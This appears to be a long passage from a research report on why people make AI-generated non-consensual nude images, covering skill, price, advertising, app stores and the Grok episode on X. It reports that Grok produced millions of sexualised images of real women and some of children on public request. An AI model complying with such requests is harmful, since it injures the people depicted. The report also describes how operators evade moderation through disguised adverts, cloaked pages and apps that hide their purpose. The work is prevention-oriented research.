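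The 4chan comments also contain some evidence on how people learn. Almost all are anonymous, but 391 users posted under a name. Of these, 172 posted images they had generated, and 71 of the 172 had started in another role, usually by joining the general discussion. Before posting their first image, 40 of the 71 (56.3%) had interacted with an "educator", someone who shared guides and files or answered requests for them. One user asked for a guide, received it and later posted a first image.

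This doesn't show that teaching turned newcomers into creators. Someone who already intends to make fakes will look for a teacher, and people who post a lot are more likely both to meet one and to share an image. The figure needs comparing with the 219 named users who posted no generated images. If 56% of them had also met an educator, the contact would explain nothing, but if only 10% had, the contact would probably matter a good deal. With only 71 people in the sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 45% to 68%. Medeiros and colleagues suggest that 56.3% may be too low because they could not count people who were already making images in June 2025, but leaving those people out could push the share in either direction. The University of Florida's *Tracing the online networks behind AI-generated nude images* (2026) wrongly presents the figure as the share of educators who had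 helped newcomers.

### Borrowing someone else's skill

A person with no skill has always been able to ask someone else to make the fake, as one of the Australian interviewees did with a friend. Requests made up 18% of the threads on r/deepfakes. On MrDeepFakes, Han and colleagues counted 830 paid requests from 707 buyers. Almost 95% of the requests received a reply, typically within 16 hours, although the reply was often just an invitation to talk privately. A handful of sellers wrote most of the replies, and one answered 531 requests.

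Most of these buyers wanted fakes of celebrities. In a random sample of 263 paid requests, only two were for fakes of people the buyer knew, one of a girl the buyer liked and one of the buyer's partner. If the sample was typical, there were about six such requests among the 830. Sellers answered both, in breach of the site's rules, and the buyer who wanted a fake of a partner reported receiving it within a week of sending a few photographs. So an unskilled person could already get a fake of a partner this way, though few seem to have tried. The model-hosting site that Hawkins and colleagues studied let users offer rewards for custom models and images. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) counts 289 requests there for deepfakes of women and 31 for deepfakes of men.

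Cui and colleagues identified 16,876 requests posted on the 4chan board in 2026, and about three-quarters concerned people who were not celebrities. A typical requester posted an ordinary photograph and said what he wanted done to it. A photograph doesn't show whether he knew the woman, but some of the people who fulfilled requests accepted only targets from real life and asked how the requester knew her.

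Most requests went unfulfilled. Cui and colleagues found a matching image for 22.6% of requests, while Medeiros and colleagues found that only 62 of 17,702 (0.4%) succeeded. Much of the gap comes from how the studies were done. Medeiros and colleagues counted only direct replies that contained an image or a file. Cui and colleagues studied a board dedicated to requests and used face recognition to look for the same person anywhere in the thread, which could also pick up images that weren't made for the requester.

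Sixty-one named providers posted a fifth of all the material on that board, and one of them posted 780 items. Requests peaked when the one who posted 780 items opened new threads, so some people who could not make fakes were apparently waiting for someone who could. Seventeen of the 61 also gave technical advice, so people who had started by requesting fakes could learn to make them. One South Korean student learned the technique, made 177 deepfakes and sold them in chat rooms.

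In 2026, people were still asking strangers to make the images, even though undressing apps needed only a photograph, so lack of skill does not fully explain the requests. Some people may not have known about the apps or may have wanted something free. Others may have enjoyed having an audience.

### Skill or better pictures

Required skill and image quality changed together for most of this period, so it is hard to tell which one drew people in. The clearest evidence that skill mattered is that undressing apps spread even though experienced makers thought little of cheap fakes. A moderator on MrDeepFakes warned buyers that cheap fakes could not be any good, and Han and colleagues describe a market split into fast, poor fakes and expensive custom work. If poor quality had kept people away, the crude services should have stayed small. The student experiment is also consistent with this, since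 tools and tutorials more than doubled the success rate while the results still fooled nobody. However, it measured whether people could make a deepfake, not whether they would want to.

The customised models are evidence that image quality matters. The number of new celebrity models jumped in August 2024, when a better open generator came out, and by December users were uploading almost 2,400 a month. The new generator was also cheaper to adapt, so either or both improvements could explain the jump. The enthusiasts who build and share these models may also care more about quality than someone who wants to embarrass a classmate.

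The change in targets may have more to do with the number of photographs required than with the skill required. In 2018 a skilled maker could not easily fake his neighbour because he had too few pictures of her, whereas an unskilled maker can now do it with one. On the 4chan board, one family of open generators that users often customise for particular celebrities accounted for 36.4% of the celebrity images but only 18.2% of the images of other people. Undressing apps reduced both requirements at the same time, and no study has separated the two effects.

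### Evidence against the skill explanation

Some evidence suggests that ordinary people were already making such images in similar numbers before the tools became easy to use. If so, skill cannot have been the main barrier. The share of people who admitted abusing altered sexual images, by any method, was if anything lower in the three-country survey than in the earlier survey of 6,109 people, which predates most image generators. The surveys differ too much to prove a fall, but they don't show the rise one would expect if a barrier had disappeared.

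Some of today's AI users may therefore be former photo editors with a faster tool. One senior member of MrDeepFakes wrote that AI might have killed manual faking but had opened faking to people with less time or skill. The trade in manual fakes is older than deepfakes, though nobody has measured how large or steady it was. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* similarly criticizes a report for linking the growth of these services to open models without comparing the models with photo-editing software. Without that comparison, the growth of the services doesn't show how much risk open models add beyond what the older software already posed.

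The timing also fits the skill explanation poorly. An undressing program that needed no skill appeared in 2019 and shut down that June after a public outcry, well before such services drew their large audiences. Its short life or its crude images could explain the delay. If the images were the reason, quality mattered more than the skill explanation allows. Medeiros and colleagues cite evidence that activity on technical forums jumped after press coverage of the program, so publicity may have mattered too.

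Growth in the number of phone users is a weaker rival explanation, at least in rich countries, where most adults already had a smartphone in 2017. If ownership rose from 75% to 90% of adults and the share of owners who offend stayed the same, the number of offenders would rise by only a fifth. In countries where ownership doubled, the number of offenders would double without any change in the tools. Counts of visitors or images include this growth, so researchers need to measure rates per phone user by repeating the same survey question over time.

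Researchers could test the skill explanation more directly with the records of an undressing service. If its operator improved the images without changing the upload process, a jump in first-time users would suggest that the quality of the images drew them in, rather than the low skill required. No researcher has yet published such a comparison.

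## Price and how people find the tools

Even when an undressing service needs only a photograph, its users must find it and pay any charge. Price and ease of finding can vary separately, since a free tool may be hard to find, but commentators often combine them by calling such tools cheap and accessible. Researchers have recorded prices in detail but have not observed how people respond to them. They also have rough estimates of how visitors reach the services.

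### What a first image costs

For *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (2025), Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues went through 20 undressing websites in July 2024 as a customer would, but without uploading photographs. Fourteen sites offered something free. Eight of these would undress a picture for free but blurred the result or put a large watermark across it. Nineteen sites automated the work, and an image on their cheapest paid plans cost $0.31 on average, ranging from $0.06 to $1.00. The other site used a human operator and charged $20.

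The average understates the price of a first image, because most of these sites sold subscriptions or bundles of credits, so someone who wanted one picture had to pay for many. Four sites sold a single subscription that covered everything, for about $16 a month. *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026), a survey of 181 websites by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank, found a similar pattern. Sites offered one to five free images and then charged $0.10 to $0.50 for each further one, but their bundles and monthly subscriptions typically started at $9.99. Someone who wants one fake of a classmate therefore often chooses between a free image and a payment of about $10.

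Kaylee Williams examined 29 undressing apps for *There Are No Limits!* (2025). Of these, 26 had a free trial or a free tier, and only six sold single images or small bundles (Bernard, *New Study Examines Features and Policies for 29 AI ‘Undressing’ Apps*, 2025). Williams left out apps that set no adult age limit, so the 29 may be more cautious than other undressing apps.

Phone apps may offer more for free than websites do. The Tech Transparency Project, which monitors large technology companies, tested apps for its April 2026 investigation *Dangerous by Design* using only free features and pictures of women who do not exist. Some apps returned a finished nude at once. One blurred the picture until the user subscribed but left a clear thumbnail, and another displayed four images and charged only for downloads.

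Most visitors to these services probably never pay. Lakatos, in *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, studied 85 websites for Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, and Indicator puts the trade's value at up to $36 million a year. (*How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* misreports this as "over" $36 million.) If each payment were $10, that would be at most 300,000 payments a month. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online* counted almost 21 million visits to 31 such sites in May 2025, so perhaps one visit in 70 led to a payment. The two studies covered different sites and some visitors had already subscribed, but even if the revenue estimate were several times too low, most visits would not have led to a payment.

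### What free use does to a curious person

Curiosity about the technology was among the most common motives that deepfake makers gave in interviews and surveys. When the first image is free, a curious person doesn't have to decide whether the experiment is worth $10, or enter card details that connect him to it. Four of the 20 sites that Gibson and colleagues studied didn't even require an account to start. A free trial can therefore let someone commit an offence that a payment page would have interrupted. Felson and Clarke argue that people mostly weigh immediate drawbacks, which suggests that even a small charge could deter some curious users.

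Many of them may also stop after the free image. A blurred or watermarked picture may satisfy someone who only wanted to know whether the software worked, while a man who wants to humiliate his former partner needs a clear one and may pay for it. If so, free trials increase the number of people who have made one fake, but mainly those with a stronger motive go on to pay. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it.

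Users can also earn free images or discounts by recruiting others. Five of the 20 websites gave any user two or three free images for each new person who signed up, and about two-thirds of Williams's 29 apps offered credits or discounts for recruiting. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found a few TikTok accounts whose owners said they earned free credits for each video promoting a tool. A user who can't or won't pay can therefore get more images by telling his friends, some of whom had never looked for such a tool.

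There is very little evidence on the effect of price. These studies list what services charge, but only the operators know how many people gave up at the payment page. Offenders rarely mention price when researchers ask about their reasons. X limited Grok's image tool to paying users in January 2026, but it added other restrictions within days, so the effect of the charge is hard to isolate.

Operators vary their prices. Four of the 20 websites gave customers 10% to 20% off for paying in cryptocurrency, and Patane (2026), in *(Don’t) Look at This Photograph*, describes YouTube videos that sent viewers to discount codes. If police or regulators obtained an operator's sales records, researchers could check whether first purchases rose after each discount and what happened when a service withdrew its free images. Without such data, the claim that low prices turn people into offenders is only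 a reasonable inference from criminology.

### Where visitors come from

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue also estimated how people reached the ten most visited undressing websites, which received about 161 million visits from December 2025 to February 2026. The figures are approximate because they come from a commercial service that models web traffic.

| How the visitor arrived | Visits | Share |
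|---|---|---|
| Directly, for example by typing the address or using a bookmark | 84.5 million | 52.5% |
| Through unpaid search results | 40.3 million | 25.0% |
| Through a link on another website | 26.0 million | 16.1% |
| From a social network | 5.8 million | 3.6% |
| From a display advert | 4.4 million | 2.7% |

YouTube, X, Reddit, Facebook and Instagram together sent about 4.7 million of these visits, or 2.9% of the total. Telegram, a messaging app that journalists often connect with this abuse, sent only about 250,000. But Telegram hosts automated accounts that make the images, and people who use those don't need to visit a website.

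The shares count visits, and one person can make many, so they may understate how often promotion leads people to the tools, rather than their own searching. If a man taps an advert on Instagram and then returns nine times by typing the address, he adds one visit to the advert's count and nine to the direct count, although he would not have come at all without the advert. Social networks and adverts could therefore account for a much larger share of first visits than of all visits.

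The ten biggest sites are also not typical of the rest. Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers* (2026) reports that adverts mostly promote smaller services, with tens of thousands of visits or downloads. The largest services often rely on links from adult websites and content creators, and seem to have many repeat customers.

The tools are easy to find through search engines. Researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found links to them on the first page of results from Google, Bing and Yahoo, often in articles that ranked the "best" ones. Some of these articles were on unrelated websites, including one about crochet. Eight of the 20 websites that Gibson and colleagues studied paid commissions for bringing in customers, typically 25% to 50% of the revenue, which gives marketers a reason to write such articles. Patane found that marketers had also planted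 promotional documents on government and university websites, which search engines tend to trust.

Chatbots were less helpful for finding a tool. Six, including Grok, refused when the institute's researchers asked for a list. But Patane found cases where Grok named services and linked to them when people asked it in public replies on X.

The number of promotional posts is a poor measure of how many people they influence. Patane describes a network of about 45,000 accounts on X, very likely automated, that promoted one service more than 74,000 times in eleven months. Posts from the ten busiest accounts in one week received little or no response. 404 Media reports that over 70% of 410,592 online mentions of such tools between June 2020 and July 2025 were on X, but many of these also came from automated accounts.

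### From an advert to a first image

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that more than 600 identical adverts for one undressing tool appeared on Facebook and Instagram, both owned by Meta, in the United Kingdom between April and July 2025. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025) counted over 25,000 adverts for such tools across Meta's platforms that year. Indicator's *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year* (2026) found at least 11,336 more from February 2026 onwards. Meta eventually removed 85.7% of those, but many people had already seen them.

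The usual route from an advert to a first image has five steps:

1. An advert appears while someone is looking at other things. Its wording only hints at what the tool does, and part of the picture is covered, which makes it harder for moderators to catch.
2. He taps it and reaches a harmless-looking address, which forwards him to the service. Some operators show automated reviewers an innocent page instead.
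3. The service displays examples of undressed women and may ask him to confirm that he is an adult. Of 163 websites that people could reach from the United Kingdom in April 2026, only two checked users' ages, and 100 did not even ask.
4. He signs in, often with an account he already has. Twelve of the 20 websites in Gibson and colleagues' study accepted a Google login.
5. He uploads a photograph, receives a free image and sees an offer to sell him more, or a clearer version.

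Adverts are a more likely source of new offenders than search engines, even if they bring in fewer visits. Someone who types a request into a search engine has already decided what he wants, while a person who taps a vague advert may only be curious, and perhaps doesn't think of a particular woman until the service asks for a photograph. However, Indicator found that some adverts led to services that did not deliver the promised nudes and were apparently scams.

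### App stores in 2026

In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project found 55 apps that could undress women in Google's store and 47 in Apple's, and each company then removed more than two dozen. In April, about 40% of the apps that the group's testers found by searching the stores for related terms could still undress women. The stores also suggested further search terms and ran adverts for some of these apps. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue easily found undressing apps in both stores in March but found none when it repeated its searches in June. Pal (2026), in *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone*, reported that Apple removed more apps in July, after legal action.

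The June result shows that the obvious search terms had stopped working, but many of the apps were still available. For the Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify Apps* (2026), published in October, testers set up accounts for a fictional 13-year-old boy. Both stores blocked the most explicit words, but the testers still found 135 apps that could make sexual deepfakes, mainly by searching for ordinary photo and video terms. The apps had 5.5 billion downloads in total, but many were general editing tools, so that figure doesn't show how many people abuse them.

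An ordinary offender may already have a suitable app on his phone. In *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*, Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026) tested 155 face-swapping apps found through ordinary store searches. None was presented as an undressing app, but 70% had no technical safeguard against nude images. To find a tool, someone with such an app only has to discover what it can do.

Other apps hide their purpose. Bot Mutiny's *Nudify Apps Network* (2026) summarises a *WIRED* investigation into more than 400 connected apps and web addresses that posed as everyday tools, such as language lessons. After installation, each app contacted a server that controlled whether the user saw the sexual version. One apparent trigger was arriving through an advert on Meta's networks. *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that researchers traced the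 network to Chinese developers.

Blocking search terms therefore hinders someone who searches an app store for the obvious word, as a curious teenager might, but does little to stop someone who follows an advert. Few young people in Thorn's 2024 survey had made deepfake nudes, but most of those who had done so got their tool from an app store. The share using app stores may have fallen since the stores blocked those search terms, but nobody has repeated the question.

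### Whether exposure creates demand

Removing promotion would reduce the number of offenders if promotion creates demand, but would mostly move people to other services if it only serves existing demand.

Traffic has been steadier than one would expect if adverts were creating many new users. Indicator found that ten leading websites received over 10 million visits in October 2025, only 4% more than six months earlier, although thousands of adverts ran that year. Visits to one well-known service's main address more than doubled over a similar period, so many visitors may have moved from one site to another. There is no clear long-term growth either. According to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, researchers counted 24 million unique visitors to 34 services in one month of 2023, close to the almost 21 million visits to 31 sites in May 2025. The institute's latest figure, over 40 million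 visitors a month, covers 181 sites, so the longer list may explain the increase.

Operators seem to think promotion is worth paying for, since one claims to have paid over $2.6 million in commissions. But an advert can be profitable even if it only takes customers from a competitor. Suppose a campaign brings 100,000 new visitors to one site. If all the other services together get 90,000 fewer new visitors as a result, the campaign has added only about 10,000 people to the market. If the other services lose nobody, it has added all 100,000. The site's own records look the same in both cases, so researchers need visitor totals across many services to tell them apart.

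Exposure is more likely to create demand among people who didn't know the tools existed, since they couldn't have searched for them. Adverts and news coverage are both well suited to reaching these people. Existing demand probably explains most visits to the big websites, but the source of people's first visits is unknown. For ordinary offenders, the first visit matters more than later ones, because many of them may make only a few images.

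To learn more, researchers could compare first-time visits to all services in countries where an advertising campaign ran with visits in similar countries where it did not. They could also look at daily traffic around bursts of news. In the institute's sample, coverage of sexual deepfakes rose from 3,307 items in December 2025 to 18,510 in January 2026, mainly because of Grok, but the institute published traffic only as a three-month total, which hides any rise that followed.

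The third kind is data on removals. Between March and June 2026 the app stores stopped returning results for the obvious search terms. If visits to undressing websites rose by as much as app use fell, people who wanted the tools had found them elsewhere. If app use and website visits fell in total, some people had been using the tools only because the stores made them easy to get. Downloads would be a poor measure of app use here, because the October investigation found that apps kept working on phones after the stores had removed them.

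## Speed and built-in distribution: image editing by Grok on X

From December 2025, Grok would edit a photograph when someone on X asked it to in a public reply, so people there did not have to look for an undressing app. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes Grok and owned X at the time. Within about three weeks, it made the editing tool easier to use, then charged for it, then restricted it. The episode is the closest thing available to a natural experiment on speed and convenience, but the changes overlapped and most of the resulting counts are of images, not people.

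### One public reply in place of four steps

Grok merged the four steps that Fontana and colleagues list. The tool was part of X, the photograph was usually already in somebody's post, and Grok published the result in the same thread, so a user only had to write a sentence.

Paul Bouchaud of AI Forensics, a European non-profit, collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) reports that 95.3% of them were replies, and that in 97.5% of those replies the person calling on Grok had not written the original post. These figures include people who were only asking Grok a question, but calling on Grok under someone else's post was already a habit on X before many people used it for abuse.

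Grok saved users time before and after the image was made, because they did not have to find a service, save a photograph or choose where to send the result. Making the image was already quick, since undressing apps returned a fake within seconds or minutes, and tests of face-swapping apps by Daffalla and colleagues showed that the capability was not rare. Grok differed even more from asking a stranger to make the image, since most requests on the 4chan board that Cui and colleagues studied went unfulfilled.

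Edited images also appeared on X automatically, so a victim and her friends could come across them without anyone sending them. The Star's *Musk's Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg article, describes a 23-year-old student who had posted a picture of herself with her boyfriend. On New Year's Day she found that one stranger had used Grok to sexualise it and another had then altered the result. She and her friends reported the images and got no answer.

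### A timeline of the restrictions

Most of the dates below come from AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026). The dates from 17 to 30 December come from The Quint, an Indian news site that searched X for early requests, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group.

| Date | Event | What changed for a user |
|---|---|---|
| 17 December 2025 | Earliest recent request of this kind that The Quint found Grok fulfilling | Editing by public reply already worked, free of charge |
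| 27 to 30 December | Requests rose to hundreds | More examples to see and copy |
| 29 December | One-click editing of pictures on X became popular | Less effort |
| 31 December | Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini | Publicity and apparent approval |
| 2 January 2026 | French authorities opened an investigation | Slightly more legal risk |
| 3 January | Musk said that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences | Slightly more legal risk |
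| 8 January | The European Commission extended an order for X to keep its records on Grok | Nothing directly |
| 9 January | X limited image generation by Grok's account to paying users | A charge, and billing details |
| 12 January | Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation; Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok | No access in two countries |
| 14 January | X announced a block on editing real people into revealing clothing; California's attorney general opened an investigation | Refusals, for subscribers too |

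Some reports date the charge to 8 January and the block to 15 January, probably because of time zones. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) confirms that the block applied to subscribers. Neither measure covered Grok's separate app and website, where people could still make sexual images in private. Holyrood reports that, as of 15 January, 29 of 101 sexualised images of children that the Center for Countering Digital Hate had identified were still publicly accessible on X.

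Investigations and lawsuits continued throughout 2026. Early in the year, the European Commission opened a formal investigation of X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. In June, dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician were still accessible on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, put the legal risk from Grok at over €460 million in its stock market filing. In July, xAI sued one of its own users. *Elon Musk Trained Grok Users to Expect Sexual Deepfakes* (Novak, 2026) reports that xAI's court filing listed at least 244 users arrested over child sexual abuse material. In September, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection found that Grok was still generating banned content, according to *X continues to host CSAM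 content* (Hutchinson, 2026).

Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX in November. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*, quotes the company's answer that people who tried to make such material had worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". That may be true of some later users, but AI Forensics found that plain requests were enough in the public replies of late December. This matters because few ordinary offenders would work hard to defeat a filter.

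### Estimates of the number of images

The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) gives the best-known figure, three million sexualised images in 11 days. The estimate comes from a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok posted on X between 29 December and 8 January. An AI tool classed 12,995 of the sample (65%) as sexualised, which scales up to about three million, or 190 a minute. The researchers also identified 101 sexualised images of children in the sample, with a manual check, and estimated a total of about 23,000. Because that estimate rests on only 101 cases, sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000.

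The three million images include any photorealistic picture of a person in underwear, swimwear or similar clothing, or in a sexual pose, so not all of them are sexual deepfakes. The researchers did not see the requests or the original photographs, so they could not tell whether the person had consented, was already wearing a bikini in the original, or was real.

Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported a lower figure in the *New York Times* article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*. They ran two AI models on 525,000 images from the first week of January, one to find women and the other to judge whether the picture was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the images Grok posted from 31 December to 8 January, or 1.8 million of 4.4 million, were sexualised images of women. Their figure is lower at least partly because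 they counted only women and chose a cautious threshold.

Genevieve Oh, an independent researcher, produced the hourly figure by counting images from Grok's account over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January. She found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressing images an hour, against an average of 79 for the five other leading websites. She also calculated that 85% of Grok's images were sexualised. Together these figures imply about 190,000 images of all kinds a day, fewer than the 490,000 a day that the *New York Times* total averages. She may have seen only some of Grok's posts, or chosen a quieter day. Daffalla and colleagues mistakenly call her average a peak.

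Oh's comparison with other websites also covers only images that websites display, whereas undressing services make theirs in private. The 31 sites in the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's 2025 count together averaged about 670,000 visits a day. If half of those visits had produced an image, the sites would have made more than the roughly 270,000 sexualised images a day that the Center for Countering Digital Hate attributes to Grok. Grok was exceptional in how many images it published, but it is unclear whether it was exceptional in how many it made.

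It is hard to estimate from these counts how many people were involved. In Bouchaud's sample, 8,500 users requested 20,000 images, or about 2.4 each. At that ratio, three million images would mean about 1.3 million people, but a sample misses most of what each person requests, so the true number is probably well below that. Nobody knows how many of them had committed image-based abuse before.

### Before and after each change

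The best before-and-after figures also come from the *New York Times*. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post of 31 December and over 4.4 million in the nine days after it, about 14 times as many. These totals include harmless pictures.

The one-click feature came two days before Musk's post, and combining two of the counts gives a rough idea of what each contributed. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's total of 4.6 million starts on 29 December, so subtracting the 4.4 million leaves about 200,000 images for 29 and 30 December. This suggests a daily rate of about:

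- 16,000 from 22 to 28 December;
- 100,000 on 29 and 30 December, with one-click editing;
- 490,000 from 31 December to 8 January, after Musk's post.

On these figures, the number of images rose sixfold with the easier tool and another fivefold with the publicity. But the two totals come from separate data collections, and an error of 5% in either could reduce the middle figure to zero. The Quint also noticed a rise in requests on 27 December, so some of the growth began before the feature arrived.

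There is less evidence about the effect of charging for image generation. According to AI Forensics, verified accounts, which mostly belong to subscribers, made 22% of Grok's images before 9 January and virtually all of them afterwards. If subscribers had made as many images as before and nobody else had paid, the total would have fallen by 78%. Conger and colleagues report a significant fall but give no figure.

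In AI Forensics' sample, the share of images showing people in minimal clothing also fell, from about half in late December to under 10% by 13 and 14 January. The group credits new safeguards. But X announced its block only on 14 January, and Futurism notes that the paywall introduced five days earlier still let subscribers undress people. X may have tightened its filters before announcing the block, the remaining users may have wanted other kinds of images, or the craze may have passed.

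Image editing also became a much smaller part of what people did with Grok. In Bouchaud's sample from late December, at least a quarter of the posts mentioning Grok asked for an image. In February and March, only 2.5% of the public conversations that Fontana and colleagues collected contained an image. Part of this drop is due to a difference in method, because Bouchaud counted requests while Fontana and colleagues counted images delivered, and people who had not paid could still ask for images.

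### What continued after the restrictions

Fontana and colleagues have published the most careful study of the episode, but it covers only the period after the restrictions. After X refused them official access to its data, they used ten accounts to visit Grok's public replies page at random times from 19 February to 27 March 2026 and save the latest conversations. They collected 2,039,067 conversations. Of these, 51,477 contained an image made by Grok, and they could retrieve the images for 50,041 of those.

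An AI model flagged 2,643 of these as cases where a user had explicitly asked for a sexual image of a real person and Grok had complied. One researcher then checked every flagged conversation and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the full sample. Excluding the 57 in which the user claimed to be the person pictured gives 2.94%. The model rarely missed a case in a validation sample, but the researchers sometimes disagreed about what counted as intimate, and they could not verify consent. Using one person for the final check limited how many people had to see the material, but made the results somewhat less reliable.

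The 3% figure and the earlier 65% of Grok's images measure different things, so they do not show that abuse fell. The Center for Countering Digital Hate classified pictures by what they showed, while Fontana and colleagues required an explicit request and an image that complied with it. A holiday photograph in a bikini would therefore count in the first figure but not in the second. Fontana and colleagues have no comparable data from before the restrictions and say they cannot tell whether abuse rose or fell. They found that it continued throughout the 37 days, usually in a low single-digit percentage of image conversations, with one day slightly above 6%.

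Of the confirmed conversations, 85.9% concerned one person, and 80.9% of the people targeted presented as women. An AI model labelled 22.7% of the targets as private individuals, 25.1% as content creators and 23.9% as celebrities, but only 52% of the labels were right in a sample the researchers checked. They treat the share of private individuals as a low estimate because some people labelled otherwise may have been private. However, some people labelled as private may not have been, so the true share could be higher or lower. A private individual is also not necessarily someone the user knows, and none of the Grok studies measured how often users knew their targets.

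The 1,526 cases came from 839 users, or 4.2% of everyone in the sample who had asked for an image. Of these users, 669 (79.7%) appeared once. The other 170 accounted for 56.2% of cases, and the nine most active accounted for a fifth, about 34 each. The users with a single case look like the curious or impulsive people this research is interested in, but sampling makes the group seem larger than it is. If the researchers captured one conversation in ten, someone who had made five such requests and appeared in the data at all would appear only once about 80% of the time.

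Almost all of these people were presumably subscribers who had given X their payment details. They were making their requests in public, despite a policy that forbade them and weeks of news about investigations. They are a more determined group than the people who tried the free tool at New Year, so the proportion of one-time users in January could have been quite different.

### Novelty, publicity, price and moderation

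Grok had merged the four steps before the surge. It was already fulfilling such requests in public replies by 17 December, but The Quint found a noticeable rise only ten days later. The delay suggests that convenience alone was not enough, though it doesn't show that convenience was unimportant. People can't use a tool they haven't heard of, so convenience may have no effect until a tool is publicized. In that case, it would be a mistake for a study to credit the rise to convenience or publicity alone.

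Musk's post also presented undressing a person in a photograph as a joke, made by the platform's owner at his own expense. Criminologists who think that settings can prompt people to offend would expect this to draw in some people who would otherwise have felt that the act was wrong. X's head of product said that engagement in early January was the highest in the company's history, so more people were coming to the platform at the same time.

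Novelty probably explains part of the early peak. It fits the steep rise and the rapid change in the images by mid-January better than it fits the persistence of abuse into late March. But by then the charge for using the tool had removed most casual users, and nobody knows how long their interest would have lasted if the tool had stayed free.

The five days between the charge and the announced block offer the best chance to isolate the effect of price, but two other factors may also have reduced use. Governments were threatening X throughout, which may have worried users as well as the company. The charge also reduced anonymity, because subscribers hand over billing information. In *Grok'd*, the Centre for Information Resilience, which investigates online abuse, argues that this makes paying users much easier to trace and that even payment in cryptocurrency puts off casual abusers. If use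 fell on 9 January, the cost may have deterred some people and having to give their names may have deterred others.

Moderation is the clearest difference between Grok and its competitors. ChatGPT and Google's image tools also edit a picture in seconds from a typed request, but Bloomberg's article reports that ChatGPT refused when tested. The Centre for Information Resilience notes that these tools have been far less visibly abused at scale. That may be partly because their output is private and so harder to see. Still, the comparison suggests that a fast and easy tool doesn't produce a surge of this kind when it refuses the request. It can't show how much a permissive tool would have been abused if its images had stayed private.

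### Whether speed matters in itself

There are two reasons to expect a faster tool to attract more offenders. First, people give immediate rewards more weight than later ones, and a joke under someone's post is funnier within a minute than the next day. Second, requesting an image from Grok on X also published it, so there was no pause between making a picture and sending it.

A fair amount of the evidence is compatible with impulse. A keyword search by the Centre for Information Resilience found 1,641 requests in one hour on 7 January. More than half of them closely resembled one another, which suggests that people were copying what they had just seen. Only six of the 20 most prolific accounts had joined X in 2025, so the analysts' suspicion that users were creating new accounts to avoid being held responsible was wrong for most of these users. People who use their long-standing accounts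 probably have not planned the act carefully, or do not think they have anything to hide.

More than half of the abuse that Fontana and colleagues found came from people who returned at least once. Impulse can explain how some of them started but not why they continued, since someone who makes 34 requests has had 33 chances to reconsider. For repeat users, speed probably matters because each further image takes almost no time or effort.

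Only 2.8% of the image conversations in the later study had pictures that the researchers could no longer retrieve, including any that X removed. This is weak evidence against widespread regret, because if many people had acted without thinking and regretted it, some would have deleted their posts. But the figure excludes posts deleted before the researchers saw them, and a person can regret a post without taking it down, particularly after the damage is done.

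Grok's private app and website would be a better test of whether the audience mattered, since they were as fast as the public account but didn't have an audience built in. AI Forensics analysed 2,000 conversations from outside X in January and found that the overwhelming majority contained nudity or sexual activity, more explicit than anything in the public replies. So some users didn't need an audience. But the sample doesn't show total volume, and it includes invented people as well as deepfakes, so we can't tell from it how many users wanted a picture of someone real and would have been content to keep it private. If xAI released daily counts for both routes, researchers could see whether private use rose when X restricted the public one. If private use rose by as much as public use fell, that would mean the audience had hardly mattered.

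A controlled experiment could separate the effect of impatience from that of having no pause before publishing. To avoid producing any abuse, it could use unflattering caricatures of volunteers. One group would receive each picture at once and publish it in the same action. A second would wait an hour for the picture, and a third would receive it at once but have to confirm an hour later that they wanted it published. Fewer requests in the second group than in the first would suggest that impatience matters. If the third group made as many requests as the first but cancelled many of them, the lack of a pause would be the better explanation.

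## Realism: how convincing a fake has to be

A fake can be realistic because it is a good likeness, so that people who know the woman recognise her, or because viewers believe it is a real photograph. A caricature is often a good likeness, but nobody mistakes it for a photograph. The Grok images of early 2026 looked like photographs, but few viewers can have thought they were real, because a chatbot's account had posted them in reply to a request. The kind and degree of realism an offender needs depend on what he wants to do with the picture.

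### Purposes that need only a likeness

A man who makes a fake for his own sexual use knows that it is fake, so it doesn't have to deceive anyone. Le and Döring (2026), in *Perspectives on Non-consensual Deepfake Pornography*, analysed 134 Reddit posts about particular cases, written by offenders, victims and people who had come across the images. One man, who called the habit addictive, wrote that he had given up ordinary pornography for fakes of his friends. A picture's likeness to someone he knew evidently mattered more to him than whether it was real. He may be unusual, and a badly fitted face might have spoiled the effect. But people pasted faces onto pornographic stills for decades before AI, so fairly crude work must have satisfied some of them.

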